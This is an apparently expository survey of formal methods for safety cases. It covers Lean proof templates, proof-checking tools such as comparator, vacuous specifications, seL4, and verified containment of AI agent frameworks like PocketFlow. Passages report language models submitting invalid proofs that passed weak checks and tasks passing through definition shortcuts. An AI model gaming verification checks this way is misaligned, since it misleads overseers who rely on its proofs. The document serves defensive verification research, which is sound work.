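Few safety engineers write Lean, so a group at the University of Toronto built tools to write much of it for them. *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases* (Murphy, Chechik and colleagues, 2021) describes the group's framework, in which a claim consists of a set X and a property P, and means that every element of X has P. For a claim about the gateway, X might be the set of all forwarded requests, and P might be "names a permitted target and reaches the log first".

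An engineer can divide such a claim by domain or by property. Dividing by domain splits X into smaller sets, such as requests to write and requests to send data. This step is valid only if the smaller sets together cover X, which is the completeness premise again. Dividing by property splits P into simpler properties, such as "names a permitted target" and "reaches the log first". This step is valid only if the simpler properties together imply P. Murphy and colleagues proved theorems in Lean giving general conditions under which each kind of division is deductive.

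The theorems give engineers reusable templates, but engineers can still fill them in wrongly, so someone had to review every use of the earlier templates by hand. Viger, Murphy and colleagues identified this as the weakness of those templates in *A Lean Approach to Building Valid Model-Based Safety Arguments*, and had Lean check the completed template as well. The group later developed this method into a tool called ForeMoSt.

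Murphy and colleagues demonstrate the process on a vending machine:

1. The engineer draws a model of the machine in MMINT-A, the group's software for managing system models and safety cases. The model consists of states and labelled steps between them, such as paying and serving.
2. MMINT-A translates the model into Lean.
3. The engineer chooses the claim and the sub-claims from a catalogue of about 30 common patterns, without writing Lean. The claim here is that the machine restarts only after someone has paid. One sub-claim relates paying to serving, and the other is that the machine restarts only after serving.
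4. The tool produces a proof obligation, a statement that needs a proof before the step counts as valid. It states that every run of the machine that satisfies the sub-claims also satisfies the claim.
5. Lean searches a store of ready-made proofs for ones that fit these patterns, and returns a complete or partial proof to the engineer.

A complete proof gives the safety case a machine-checked argument for that step. A partial proof is harder to interpret, because the step may be invalid or may be valid for a reason that the store doesn't cover. An engineer may need to know Lean to find out which, even though the catalogue was supposed to make that unnecessary.

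One of the stored proofs needs a premise that is easy to miss in English. It concludes that the machine serves only after payment, from the premises that the machine does not serve before payment and that payment happens at some point. The second premise is needed because the usual formal version of "not before payment" places no restriction on runs in which nobody ever pays, so a machine that always served drinks for free would satisfy it. Reviewers reading the English would probably miss this gap, because "not before payment" and "only after payment" sound the same.

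Viger and colleagues applied their method to two safety case studies from the literature, and the group later used further published examples to show that ForeMoSt can handle large models and several types of model. These examples show that the method works on realistic arguments. They are weaker evidence that it finds mistakes reviewers miss, and the vending machine example contains no step that Lean rejects. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge trade-offs among usability, expressiveness, automation and integration with other tools. For instance, the catalogue makes the tool easier to use, but an engineer whose property doesn't fit any pattern has to write it in Lean.

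Checking an argument's steps takes a lot of work with or without such tools. *PLACIDUS* (2024), on safety cases for families of similar products, describes formalising an argument and verifying its steps as costly. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) describes the alternative, checking informal cases by hand, as difficult, expensive and error-prone. Templates reduce the work of formalising because one general proof serves many safety cases, and only its conditions need checking each time.

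Even when a step is valid, establishing its premises can be most of the work. In an example from *PLACIDUS*, a claim about a system is supported by model checking, an automated search through the behaviour of a model for violations of a property. The claim follows from four sub-claims, but the search settles only one of them, that it found no violations. The other three are that the model represents the system, that the specification captures the intended property, and that the search method is sound.

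*Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (2019) handles a similar step by using the proof assistant Isabelle to store the English claim, the theorem and the argument that connects them. Its example is Tokeneer, an access-control system with a security requirement that engineers have stated both in English and formally. The theorem establishes that the formal model of the system satisfies the formal requirement. Two further sub-claims, that the model is valid and that the formal requirement is valid, usually need an informal argument about how people produced and checked the model and the requirement.

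### Generating an argument or translating one

A safety case can also go out of date when engineers change the design. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) addresses this by generating the safety case from an architecture model, a formal description of a system's components and connections. Engineers write logical rules that define what would establish each kind of claim. The tool applies these rules to the model, using results from other formal analyses where a rule requires them.

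For the coding agent, a rule might be that the agent's access is under control if every connection from the model to the disk or the network passes through the gateway. If an engineer adds a direct connection to a database on the network, the next run of the tool can't establish that claim. If the argument were written in a separate document instead, it would stay unchanged until someone noticed the new connection.

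Gacek and colleagues argue that their generated cases are more rigorous than traditional ones because they have a formal logical foundation and a direct link to the architecture model. This is reasonable for the steps the rules cover, but the rules are themselves premises. If a rule leaves out shared memory as a route between components, every safety case the tool generates will have the same gap. The rules also won't cover a connection that exists in the running system but not in the model.

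Other methods start from an argument that people have already written and translate its claims into a form that a solver can process. A solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints. To test a step, one can ask the solver for values that make all the sub-claims true and the parent claim false. Suppose the gateway takes at most 1 second, the log takes at most 1 second, and the parent claim is that the two together take at most 1.5 seconds:

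```
g ≤ 1        l ≤ 1        g + l > 1.5
```

The solver can return g = 1 and l = 1, which is a counterexample to the step. If no counterexample exists, the step is valid. A counterexample helps reviewers by giving them a concrete case to examine instead of a failed proof.

*Trusta* (2023) combines this kind of formal reasoning with large language models, so users can start from claims in ordinary language. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 summary mentions a related method in which a language model first turns the claims into a network of named things and relations, using a standard vocabulary. An answer set programming solver, which looks for sets of facts that satisfy a collection of logical rules, then checks whether the claims are consistent.

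A safety case needs its sub-claims to imply the claim above them, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. "The gateway checks every request to write" and "the agent sends data only to approved addresses" are consistent, but the first does not imply the second. A consistency check can reveal that two modules rely on contradictory assumptions, which Kelly wanted his module interfaces to expose, but it can't reveal a missing premise. A language model translating the claims may also produce a formal claim that differs in meaning from the English one.

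### Errors that survive a formal check

Graydon doubts that any of this addresses the errors that matter. He searched four digital libraries and examined 20 papers that proposed formalising safety or similar arguments. Several claimed or suggested benefits, but none offered substantial evidence. Eleven proposed putting some or all of an argument's content into symbolic logic, and only one of those tried to show that real arguments contain the errors such logic could catch.

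That paper relied on a review by Greenwell and colleagues, who had found fallacies in three real safety arguments. Graydon went back to the list and concluded that none of the seven kinds was strictly formal, meaning that a reader could detect it from the structure of the argument alone. He then explained how each could survive in a formal version:

| Fallacy | Instances | How it could survive a proof checker |
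|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | The author writes a rule that connects an unsuitable reason to the conclusion |
| Fallacious use of language | 10 | The symbols are precise, but the English definitions behind them are ambiguous |
| Omitting key evidence | 5 | The checker can't know what evidence the claim needs |
| Red herring | 5 | The author writes a rule that gives weight to an irrelevant premise |
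| Hasty generalisation | 4 | The author asserts that what holds for some cases holds for all |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | The author asserts a false rule from which the conclusion follows |
| Fallacy of composition | 2 | The checker doesn't know how the parts interact in reality |

Graydon illustrates the problem of ambiguous language with a short program in Prolog, a logic programming language. From the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, the program derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The derivation follows the rules of logic, but each premise is true in a different sense of "bank". A human reader sees the mistake at once, but Prolog can't detect it because it treats both uses of "bank" as the same symbol.

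He also objects to Rushby's division of labour. If experts review only the informal premises, they may approve a premise that is acceptable alone but unsuitable for how the argument uses it. His example is a measurement of a program's running time, made on the false assumption that nothing interrupts the program. Only someone who sees where the argument uses the measurement can tell whether that assumption matters.

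This objection applies to the two-layer approach. A contract helps if it lists "nothing interrupts the program" among its assumptions, but it doesn't help with assumptions nobody has written down, so someone still needs to read the premises and the argument together.

Formality may also make safety cases harder for readers to understand. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors use safety cases, and many of them have never learned symbolic logic. Graydon warns that if a formal argument confuses them, the resulting mistakes could outnumber the ones the checker prevents. He cites an earlier proposal by Haley and colleagues that closely resembles the two-layer approach, in which informal "inner" arguments support the premises of a formal "outer" argument. Some of their industrial partners saw no use for the outer argument and wanted to go straight to the inner ones.

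The Toronto group (Murphy and colleagues) responds by formalising less. They agree that a safety case is not a proof and that people from different backgrounds have to understand it, and they consider full formalisation unrealistic and undesirable. Their templates apply only to parts of a case that already depend on deduction, usually implicitly, and the rest can stay in English. This answers much of the objection about readers and some of the objection about cost.

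The templates don't fully answer the objection about errors. Murphy and colleagues cite Greenwell's review as evidence that real safety cases contain fallacies, but Graydon had already argued that a proof checker would not have caught those fallacies. The templates might still help indirectly. For example, an author might generalise hastily from three tested routes to all routes. A domain template would require the author to claim that those three are the only routes. A checker can't detect that the claim is false, but a reviewer now has a specific sentence to question. Graydon counters that a careless author will simply assert the sentence.

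The counts in Greenwell's review can't settle this, because the review covers only three arguments and its human reviewers would have missed any formal errors that people tend to overlook. Graydon notes that two reviewers each missed fallacies that the other found, and that nobody knows how well people spot formal fallacies in safety arguments. Rushby had called for experiments on whether formalisation helps, and Graydon credits him as the only proponent in the survey to properly acknowledge that the benefit was still a hypothesis.

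Graydon proposed several such experiments. In one, two groups of volunteers review the same argument, one looking only for informal fallacies and the other for both formal and informal ones. The difference in time would show how much effort automatic checking could save, and the number of formal fallacies the second group missed would show how much a checker could add. Another experiment would measure how quickly and accurately managers and engineers read formal and informal versions of the same argument. To test the Toronto templates, researchers could give two groups of reviewers safety cases that each omit a hazard, with the completeness premises written out for only one group, and count how often each group finds the missing hazard.

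## Checking that a proof establishes the claim as stated

The hazard theorem has a two-line proof that anyone who knows Lean can check by eye, but proofs about real software are far longer. In 2009, seL4, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C. Its correctness proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, according to *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025). No reviewer of a safety case will read a proof that long, and none needs to, as long as a machine confirms that the proof is valid and people confirm that it proves the right statement.

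### Accepting a proof from an unknown author

Lean turns every finished proof into a proof term, a complete record of the steps, which the kernel then checks. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), Freer and Subramanian compare the proof term to a certificate in cryptography, which may be very hard to find but is routine to check. Lean's kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++. A reviewer who worries about a bug in one checker can run another independent checker, such as Nanoda, which is written in Rust.

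The kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, so a project can do without human review of proofs. The project described in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) does this. People check only whether the kernel accepted the proof and whether the statement proved is the intended one. For the project's hardware, the kernel checks only the link from the specification to the generated design files, and other software compares these files with the later versions of the circuit. A safety case that calls such a chain "machine-checked" should state which program checked each link.

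*AXLE* (2026) points out that a Lean file can compile without errors and still not prove the intended statement, because Lean lets authors define their own notation, proof-writing programs and axioms. An author can also write `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, which Lean accepts with a warning and treats as an axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. Lean's standard axioms are `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. Any other axiom on the list is an extra assumption that a reviewer has to accept or reject.

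Lean's reference manual recommends stricter checks when a proof's author might be malicious, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that language models have submitted invalid proofs that passed weaker checks. For the highest risks, the manual recommends the comparator tool.

### How comparator works

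Comparator comes from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Suppose a contractor offers a proof about the coding agent's gateway. The safety team first writes a trusted file, Challenge, which contains the statement but no proof:

```
import Gateway

theorem writes_stay_in_folder (r : Request)
    (hf : Forwarded r) (hw : IsWrite r) :
    InFolder r.file := by
  sorry
```

The imported file, which the safety team also controls, defines `Request`, `Forwarded`, `IsWrite` and `InFolder`. The contractor sends a second file, Solution, which repeats the theorem with a proof in place of `sorry`. Reservoir's *Comparator* page, in Lean's package index, describes what happens next:

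1. Comparator builds Challenge in a sandbox and exports the result in a form that other programs can read.
2. It does the same with Solution. Building a Lean file can run code that the file contains, so the sandbox limits what this code can change.
3. It compares the theorem's statement in the two files, along with every definition that the statement depends on. If Solution has its own version of `InFolder`, comparator rejects it, even if the theorem looks the same on the page.
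4. It checks the axioms that the proof uses against a permitted list. An unfinished proof fails here because of `sorry`.
5. It replays the contents of Solution through the kernel, and through Nanoda as well if the user has turned that option on.

If every step succeeds, the theorem in Solution has the same statement as the one in Challenge, uses only permitted axioms and has a proof that the kernel accepts. The documentation attaches six conditions to this guarantee:

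- The files that Challenge imports and the project's build settings are trustworthy.
- Nobody has already compiled Solution, or any other potentially hostile file, in a way that might have altered Challenge.
- The sandboxing and export programs are installed where comparator can find them.
- The sandbox works correctly on this machine, and Solution does not exploit a bug in it.
- The kernel is correct. With Nanoda turned on, it is enough for one of the two kernels to be correct.
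- The user is not running comparator from a privileged account.

A safety case that cites comparator's result should list these conditions as assumptions. The condition about imports matters most for the gateway, because the imported file formally describes what the gateway does. If that description is wrong, comparator will still accept the proof. The manual adds that Lean's logic must be sound, comparator must work, and the trusted statement must contain no mistakes.

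SafeVerify, an older tool, makes many of the same comparisons but with less protection. The table draws on Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page and comparator's documentation.

| | Comparator | SafeVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Two source files | Two files that the user has already compiled |
| Isolation | Builds both files in a sandbox | Leaves it to the user to compile in a sandbox |
| Kernel replay | The whole environment of the solution | The contents of both files, but not their imports |
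| Choice of kernel | Lean's, with Nanoda as an option | Lean's |
| Permitted axioms | A list in the settings file | The three standard axioms, unless the user edits the script |

SafeVerify may be enough if the safety team already has a secure place to compile files and trusts the imported libraries. AXLE, a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, rechecks even less in order to run faster. This suits a developer who tests thousands of draft proofs, but the final proof in a safety case needs checking only once per version, so there is little reason to give up rechecking for speed.

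Comparator and SafeVerify can also let the proof's author fill in a definition. This is useful when the task is to find an object with some property, but risky when the definition gives the claim its meaning. A contractor who could define `InFolder` could define it to be true of every file. Comparator's documentation therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, for every solution that fills in a definition.

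### Valid proofs that support nothing useful

Comparator would accept a proof of the following theorem:

```
theorem forwards_only_permitted
    (Forwarded Permitted : Prop) (waiting : Nat)
    (h1 : waiting = 0) (h2 : 0 < waiting) :
    Forwarded → Permitted := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

The conclusion is that if the gateway forwards a request, the request is permitted. The assumptions concern the number of requests waiting in a queue. Perhaps one engineer counted the queue before the new request arrived and wrote `h1`, while another counted it afterwards and wrote `h2`. The assumptions contradict each other, because no number is both zero and greater than zero. The proof uses only this contradiction, from which anything follows, so it would still work if `Permitted` were replaced by any other statement.

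A theorem of this kind is vacuous, meaning it is true only because its assumptions can never all hold. Engineers who verify hardware and software have studied the problem for decades, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces an early automatic method for detecting it to Beer and colleagues in 2001.

Contradictions are harder to spot in realistic statements. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral. The reference work they were translating into Lean lists these zeros in order of absolute value. An AI system's translation instead assumed that the zeros' real parts increased along the list. But the function has zeros with positive real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no such list can have a first entry. The theorem compiled with a complete proof, and every language model that judged the translation accepted it. Only an automatic test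 for vacuity revealed the error.

A definition can also differ from what its name suggests. Suppose the coding agent may send only a limited amount of data in each session:

```
def remaining (limit used : Nat) : Nat := limit - used

theorem never_over_limit (limit used : Nat) :
    0 ≤ remaining limit used := by
  exact Nat.zero_le _
```

The theorem holds even if the agent exceeds its limit, although it appears to rule this out. It states that the remaining allowance never drops below zero, which is true of any value of type `Nat`, the natural numbers. Lean defines 10 − 15 in this type as 0, so an agent that has sent 15 megabytes against a limit of 10 has a "remaining" allowance of 0. Lean has similar conventions elsewhere, such as defining 2 divided by 0 as 0.

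An axiom list can't reveal such a problem, because the definition affects what the statement means, not how the author proved it. Comparator would detect the problem if the contractor had changed a sound definition, but here the misleading definition is in the trusted file.

A specification can also require too little. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's collection of programs in Dafny, a language with built-in verification, includes 182 examples whose formal specification didn't match the English requirement, and all of them passed Dafny's verifier.

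### Testing a specification

An author can show that a theorem's assumptions are consistent by giving a case that satisfies all of them. If the queue assumptions were `0 < waiting` and `waiting ≤ 5`, then `waiting = 1` would satisfy both, and Lean could check it. The case should also be one that can occur in practice. Assumptions that hold only before the first request arrives are consistent, but a theorem that relies on them doesn't cover the rest of the session.

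Failing to find such a case doesn't prove that the assumptions conflict. A tool can look for a conflict directly by replacing the theorem's conclusion with `False` and trying to prove the result. If it succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs this test automatically on every statement that a reviewer opens. Mei and Douglas use a variant that needs a finished proof. They replace the conclusion with a meaningless symbol and check whether the same proof still compiles. Their vacuity checks, which also look for suspiciously easy proofs, flagged 12 of 617 statements from research projects, and experts found real defects in only four of those 12.

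ProofPatch also tests assumptions one at a time by deleting each and looking for a proof or a counterexample. Suppose the gateway's contract assumes that requests arrive one at a time, but the tool finds a proof without this assumption. Engineers can delete it, and the rest of the system has one fewer condition to meet. If the tool finds a counterexample instead, the reviewer can see a failure that the assumption rules out.

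To find out whether a specification is too weak, engineers can write deliberately broken components and check that each one fails it. For the gateway's two-line specification, three broken gateways give different results:

| Broken gateway | Does it meet the specification? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards every request | No | The specification excludes this failure |
| Handles writing and sending correctly, but forwards every request to delete | Yes | Someone must add a line about deletion |
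| Refuses every request | Yes | Someone must decide whether the claim should cover usefulness |

The same test shows that `never_over_limit` is flawed, because an agent that sends 15 megabytes despite a limit of 10 passes when it should fail. *KaPilot* (2026), a tool that generates specifications for Rust programs, automates a related check. It accepts a specification as non-vacuous only if verification succeeds on the original and fails after a deliberate change.

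Broken components reveal only the gaps that engineers think to test for. An engineer who never considers deletion won't write a gateway that mishandles it. Concrete examples have the same limitation but are easier for non-specialists to supply. A programmer can list files that the agent should and shouldn't be able to write, and engineers can turn each entry into a small theorem about `InFolder`. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes this approach for specifications written by AI and warns that some of these theorems can be hard to prove.

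A specification can be too strong as well. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build verified software, accepts machine-checked proofs that no program can satisfy a given specification, that several specifications conflict, or that the benchmark's own reference program fails. In a safety case, conflicting specifications might mean that two teams have promised properties that no single component can have.

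None of these tests compares the specification with the English claim directly. Amster and colleagues make this comparison with two language models. The first translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, so it can't repeat what the author wanted. The second compares this translation with the requirement. The method scored between 88% and 93% on average across correct and faulty specifications in four formal languages, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that saw the requirement and the specification together.

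Most of the improvement came from accepting more of the correct specifications. On Lean statements, the method caught 88.4% of the faulty ones, while a single model given the same list of errors to look for caught 95.9%. Missing a fault is usually worse for a safety case than raising a false alarm, so the single model may be the better choice here despite its lower average.

### Putting the result into the safety case

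Safety cases have often cited the output of a verification tool as a single item of evidence, without explaining how the tool reached it. Denney and Pai objected in *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification* that this leaves readers unable to judge whether the result is trustworthy or suits the claim. They developed a way at NASA's Ames Research Center to turn the output into part of the safety argument, and tried it on the autopilot of the Swift, an unmanned aircraft.

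The claim was that the autopilot correctly computes the control value for the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, during descent. An engineer first linked this English claim to a formal version in the input language of AutoCert, a tool that analyses source code. AutoCert worked out properties that hold at particular points in the program and generated verification conditions, which are small statements that together establish the formal claim. Automatic theorem provers then checked the conditions. AutoCert recorded the properties, conditions, axioms and links to the proofs in a file.

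Denney and Pai had already written GSN templates that describe how AutoCert reasons. Their safety case software, AdvoCATE, filled in the templates from the file and attached the resulting fragment below the formal claim. A reader could then follow the argument from the claim about the ailerons down to individual proofs. If AutoCert could not break down a requirement or produce a condition for it, the template required human inspection.

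The fragment shows the step from the English claim to the formal one, which a proof checker can't check. It also shows which axioms the proofs use. Denney and Pai describe several levels of scrutiny for these axioms, from simply assuming them to testing them against an executable model. But much of the fragment repeats reasoning that the theorem provers have already checked. Drawing a box for every verification condition could produce the sprawling diagrams that Haddon-Cave complained about, and Denney and Pai suggest hiding some of the detail in a hierarchy. They had not yet addressed whether AutoCert itself is trustworthy.

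With comparator, the fragment can be much shorter, because a reader doesn't need the steps inside the proof. For the coding agent's gateway, it might look like this:

```
Goal 2: The gateway forwards a request only if it names
|       a file in the folder or an approved address.
|
|-- Goal 2.1: The formal statement expresses Goal 2.
|   `-- Solution: Reviewers' record, a case that satisfies the
|                 assumptions, results for broken gateways
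|
|-- Goal 2.2: The formal statement is true of the gateway's
|   |         formal description.
|   |-- Assumption: Comparator's six conditions hold.
|   `-- Solution: Comparator's result and the list of axioms
|
`-- Goal 2.3: The running gateway matches its formal description.
```

Goal 2.3 needs support from outside the proof. Separating it from Goal 2.2 prevents a reader from mistaking comparator's result for evidence about the running program.

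### When AI systems write the proofs

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification much cheaper, and that the difficulty would move to defining the specification. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides a demanding test of the first half of this prediction, in mathematics. It gave five AI models 68 unresolved conjectures, with a budget of $300 for each, and used comparator to decide whether a proof counted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other models resolved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

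The mathematician Bloom reviewed the 18 formal statements that an AI pipeline had produced for the benchmark. The other 50 came from an existing public library. He and Adamczewski did not need to referee the proofs before accepting them, and they write that the proofs have not yet been properly "digested". A safety case can likewise use a proof without anyone refereeing it first. However, these results are in mathematics, and a model that can settle a conjecture may struggle with a large program whose behaviour nobody has described formally.

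The second half of the prediction has stronger evidence. Che and colleagues cite a test in which an AI agent translated 227 graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% had the intended meaning. Human-made collections have errors too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a machine could certify the defect, for example with a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions conflict. Many of the variants overlap, so these figures don't give an error rate.

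Definitions need as much attention as statements. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a project in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. It also notes that the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so auditing them is a much smaller job. The saving may be smaller for software. Freer and Subramanian report that the Lean model of Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, has 1,700 lines, while the proofs have 5,700. Someone who wants to know exactly what those proofs establish may have to read much of the model.

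AI systems can do some of this reading. Mei and Douglas combined language-model judges with numerical tests and vacuity checks, and tested the combination on 471 statements from their own library. Of the 105 statements it accepted, five were wrong, compared with 28 of the 178 accepted by a single language model, but it also flagged 45% of the correct statements for further review. A team that audits a handful of interface claims can handle that many false alarms, and the five errors it accepted are a reason for a person to read the accepted statements too.

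## Proving properties of the software around an AI model

The coding agent's safety case needs no claim about the model, because the gateway's proof covers every possible request, whether the model makes it by mistake, on purpose or because of text in a document it read. This is the main simplification for anyone who wants formal proofs in an AI safety case. What a large model has learned is very hard to describe formally, but its outputs reach the rest of the system through an interface, and engineers can define exactly what that interface accepts. The proof then treats the model as a component that may output anything the interface permits, in any order.

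*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) calls this the strongest position available to a method that doesn't depend on the model's internals. However, the proof can't assume that the model behaves well, so ordinary software must enforce every restriction in the claim, even against requests that no real model would make.

### The precedent of seL4

Operating system developers faced the same problem long before developers of AI agents did. seL4 is a microkernel, a small core that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers couldn't know which programs people would run on it, so their proof allows a program to do anything the processor lets an unprivileged program do. The theorem therefore holds whether a program is correct, faulty or malicious.

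Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a chain of proofs that runs from security properties down to machine code:

| Link | What the proof establishes | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Security properties to abstract specification | Everything that the specification allows respects integrity (no unauthorised changes to data) and confidentiality (no unauthorised learning of data) | 4.1 |
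| Abstract specification to detailed design | The design does only what the specification allows | 8 |
| Detailed design to C code | The code does only what the design allows | 3 |
| C code to binary | The machine code does only what the C code allows | 2 |

The three lower links are refinements. For example, the abstract specification lets the kernel run any program that is ready, while the detailed design sets a rule based on priorities. The correctness proof down to the C code took 20.5 person-years, including nine for general tools and half a person-year for writing the specifications, compared with 2.2 person-years for designing and programming the kernel. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

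Refinement made the security proofs much less work. If the code does only what the abstract specification allows, then any property that holds for everything the specification allows also holds for the code. Klein and colleagues could therefore prove integrity without looking at the C code. The proof took 7.4 person-months, and they estimate that a direct proof about the code would have taken about ten times as much work.

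Confidentiality was harder to prove because refinement doesn't always preserve it. Suppose the specification lets the kernel run either of two programs next. An implementation that chose between them according to a secret would meet the specification, but someone who watched the choices could work out the secret. The team spent 18.5 person-months removing such open choices from the specification and updating the earlier proofs. Similarly, an interface claim about what an observer can learn may not hold for a more detailed version of a component, even though a claim that the component never does something still would.

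The proofs also revealed defects. Testing and use had revealed 16 in the C code before the proof about it began in earnest, and the verification revealed another 144. The proof about the design had already exposed the flawed algorithms, so none of the 144 came from one. Most were typing errors, misread specifications or places that someone had forgotten to update.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

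seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs for the current kernel:

- The hand-written assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm processors, is correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and the kernel manages its caches and address translation correctly.
- The developers have identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory access to behave normally.
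- No device other than the processor and its memory unit accesses memory directly, or any that does behaves properly.
- For confidentiality only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can pass.

The developers know the last assumption is false. The confidentiality proof covers storage channels inside the kernel, places where one program could leave data for another to find. It does not cover timing channels, in which a program learns something from how long an operation takes. According to the abstracts for the seL4 Summit 2026, researchers are still working on a proof that the kernel prevents these too. A safety case that cites the confidentiality theorem should therefore limit its claim to storage channels.

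The compiler isn't on the list, because the proof about the binary removes the need to trust it. The seL4 project notes that some properties hold only on certain platforms and configurations, so a safety case has to state which configuration it uses. The project also reports that since 2009, developers have found no functional correctness defects in verified code, but have found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the start-up code. This is the project's own record, but it suggests that reviewers should spend their time on the assumptions.

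If the coding agent's sandbox ran on seL4, the integrity theorem could support part of Goal 3, the claim that files change and data leave only through forwarded requests. Engineers would configure the kernel so that the model and its programs could reach the gateway but not the disk or the network. File systems and most device drivers run outside the kernel, so the claim would also need evidence about them.

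### An unconstrained model and a fixed set of actions

An agent framework is the software that receives a model's outputs, calls tools and decides what happens next. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply the seL4 approach to PocketFlow, a framework that its developer describes as 100 lines long. They believe this is the first deductive verification of an agent framework.

A Dafny method with no body represents the model. Its declaration specifies only that it returns a value of type `Action`, so a proof must hold for every value of that type. Verification researchers call this "havoc". The model produces text, which a parser turns into an `Action`, a type with four variants in PocketFlow. The proof relies on the parser only to supply a value of the right type. If the parser misreads a request to open one file as a request to open another, the framework still applies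 its policy to the resulting action.

For each action, the framework produces a boundary event. This is either an effect on the outside world or, if the framework refuses the action, an event with no effect. The policy is a condition on four things:

```
Policy(s, a, e, s')

s   the framework's state before the step
a   the action that the model chose
e   the boundary event that the framework produced
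s'  the framework's state after the step
```

PocketFlow's policy allows the framework to read only files under a chosen workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and run for no more than a set number of steps.

Moon and Varshney then describe the framework twice. The abstract model states which steps are allowed, and the operational model describes how the framework carries them out. They connect the two by forward simulation, a way of proving refinement one step at a time. It has three conditions:

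1. The initial states of the two models correspond.
2. If the current states correspond, every step that the operational model can take for an action has a matching step in the abstract model for the same action. The two events correspond, and so do the states afterwards.
3. Whenever the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the matching operational step obeys the operational policy.

### One step for a request to write a file

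PocketFlow's policy has no rule about writing files, so this example adapts the method to the coding agent's gateway. The abstract model keeps a set of the files the agent has written. It allows a write only to a file in P, the set of files in the project folder. The operational model works with full paths and keeps an ordered list of completed writes. The two states correspond if the set and the list contain the same files.

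Suppose the project folder is `/work/project`, the agent has already written `main.py`, and the model now asks to write `notes.txt`.

| | Abstract model | Operational model |
|---|---|---|
| State before | {main.py} | [/work/project/main.py] |
| Check | notes.txt belongs to P | /work/project/notes.txt is inside /work/project |
| Event | Write to notes.txt | Write to /work/project/notes.txt |
| State after | {main.py, notes.txt} | [/work/project/main.py, /work/project/notes.txt] |

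The events correspond because the path and the short name refer to the same file. The states after the step correspond because each description adds that file to its record. The abstract step obeys the policy because `notes.txt` belongs to P, so the operational step writes inside the folder. If the model's output is instead a request to write `/work/other/notes.txt`, both descriptions produce an event with no effect and leave their records unchanged.

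Suppose an engineer adds a faster routine for appending to existing files and forgets the folder check. Given a request to append to a file outside the folder, the operational model produces a write, but the abstract model can only refuse. The write has no matching step, so Dafny rejects the proof. The engineer could try to make the proof pass by loosening two definitions, so that a write outside the folder corresponds to an event with no effect, and the comparison of the two records ignores files outside the folder. Condition 2 would then hold, but condition 3 would fail, because the refusal obeys the abstract policy while the write breaks the operational one.

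A proof for a whole session combines these steps and covers any sequence of actions the AI model might choose, however it chooses them. By condition 1, the two descriptions start in corresponding states, and applying condition 2 repeatedly gives an abstract run with exactly the same actions. A separate proof shows that the abstract model obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, and condition 3 extends this result to the operational model.

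### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney's Dafny files have six modules. One defines the actions and events, two contain the abstract and operational models, and the other three contain the proof obligations, the refinement proof and the final theorem. The refinement proof needs an invariant, a set of facts that stay true throughout a run. One relates the step counter to the length of the recorded history. Without the invariant, the proof would have to cover states that the framework can never reach.

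They ran the proof process four times on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents before answering. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's workflow. They don't report human effort or line counts for the specification or proof, so one can't compare the effort with seL4's. They also report no faults in PocketFlow, so it is unclear whether the proof would have found anything that ordinary tests miss.

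*Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports a fault in the control software of an agent framework. Its gate holds certain actions until someone approves them. An automated search found that if a rejection arrived after the gate had released an action, the gate recorded the action as both released and rejected. The proof tool Verus flagged the same step.

The two projects connect their proofs to running code in different ways. *Stop Means Stop* proves properties of a model that follows the Rust code line by line, then runs the model and the code on identical random sequences and compares the results. An attempt to check the code directly failed because the search got stuck in Rust's standard library. Moon and Varshney use Dafny to generate Python from the verified source, so they rely on Dafny's compiler rather than on comparing two programs. When they tested the generated Python with permitted and forbidden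 actions, it recorded only permitted events.

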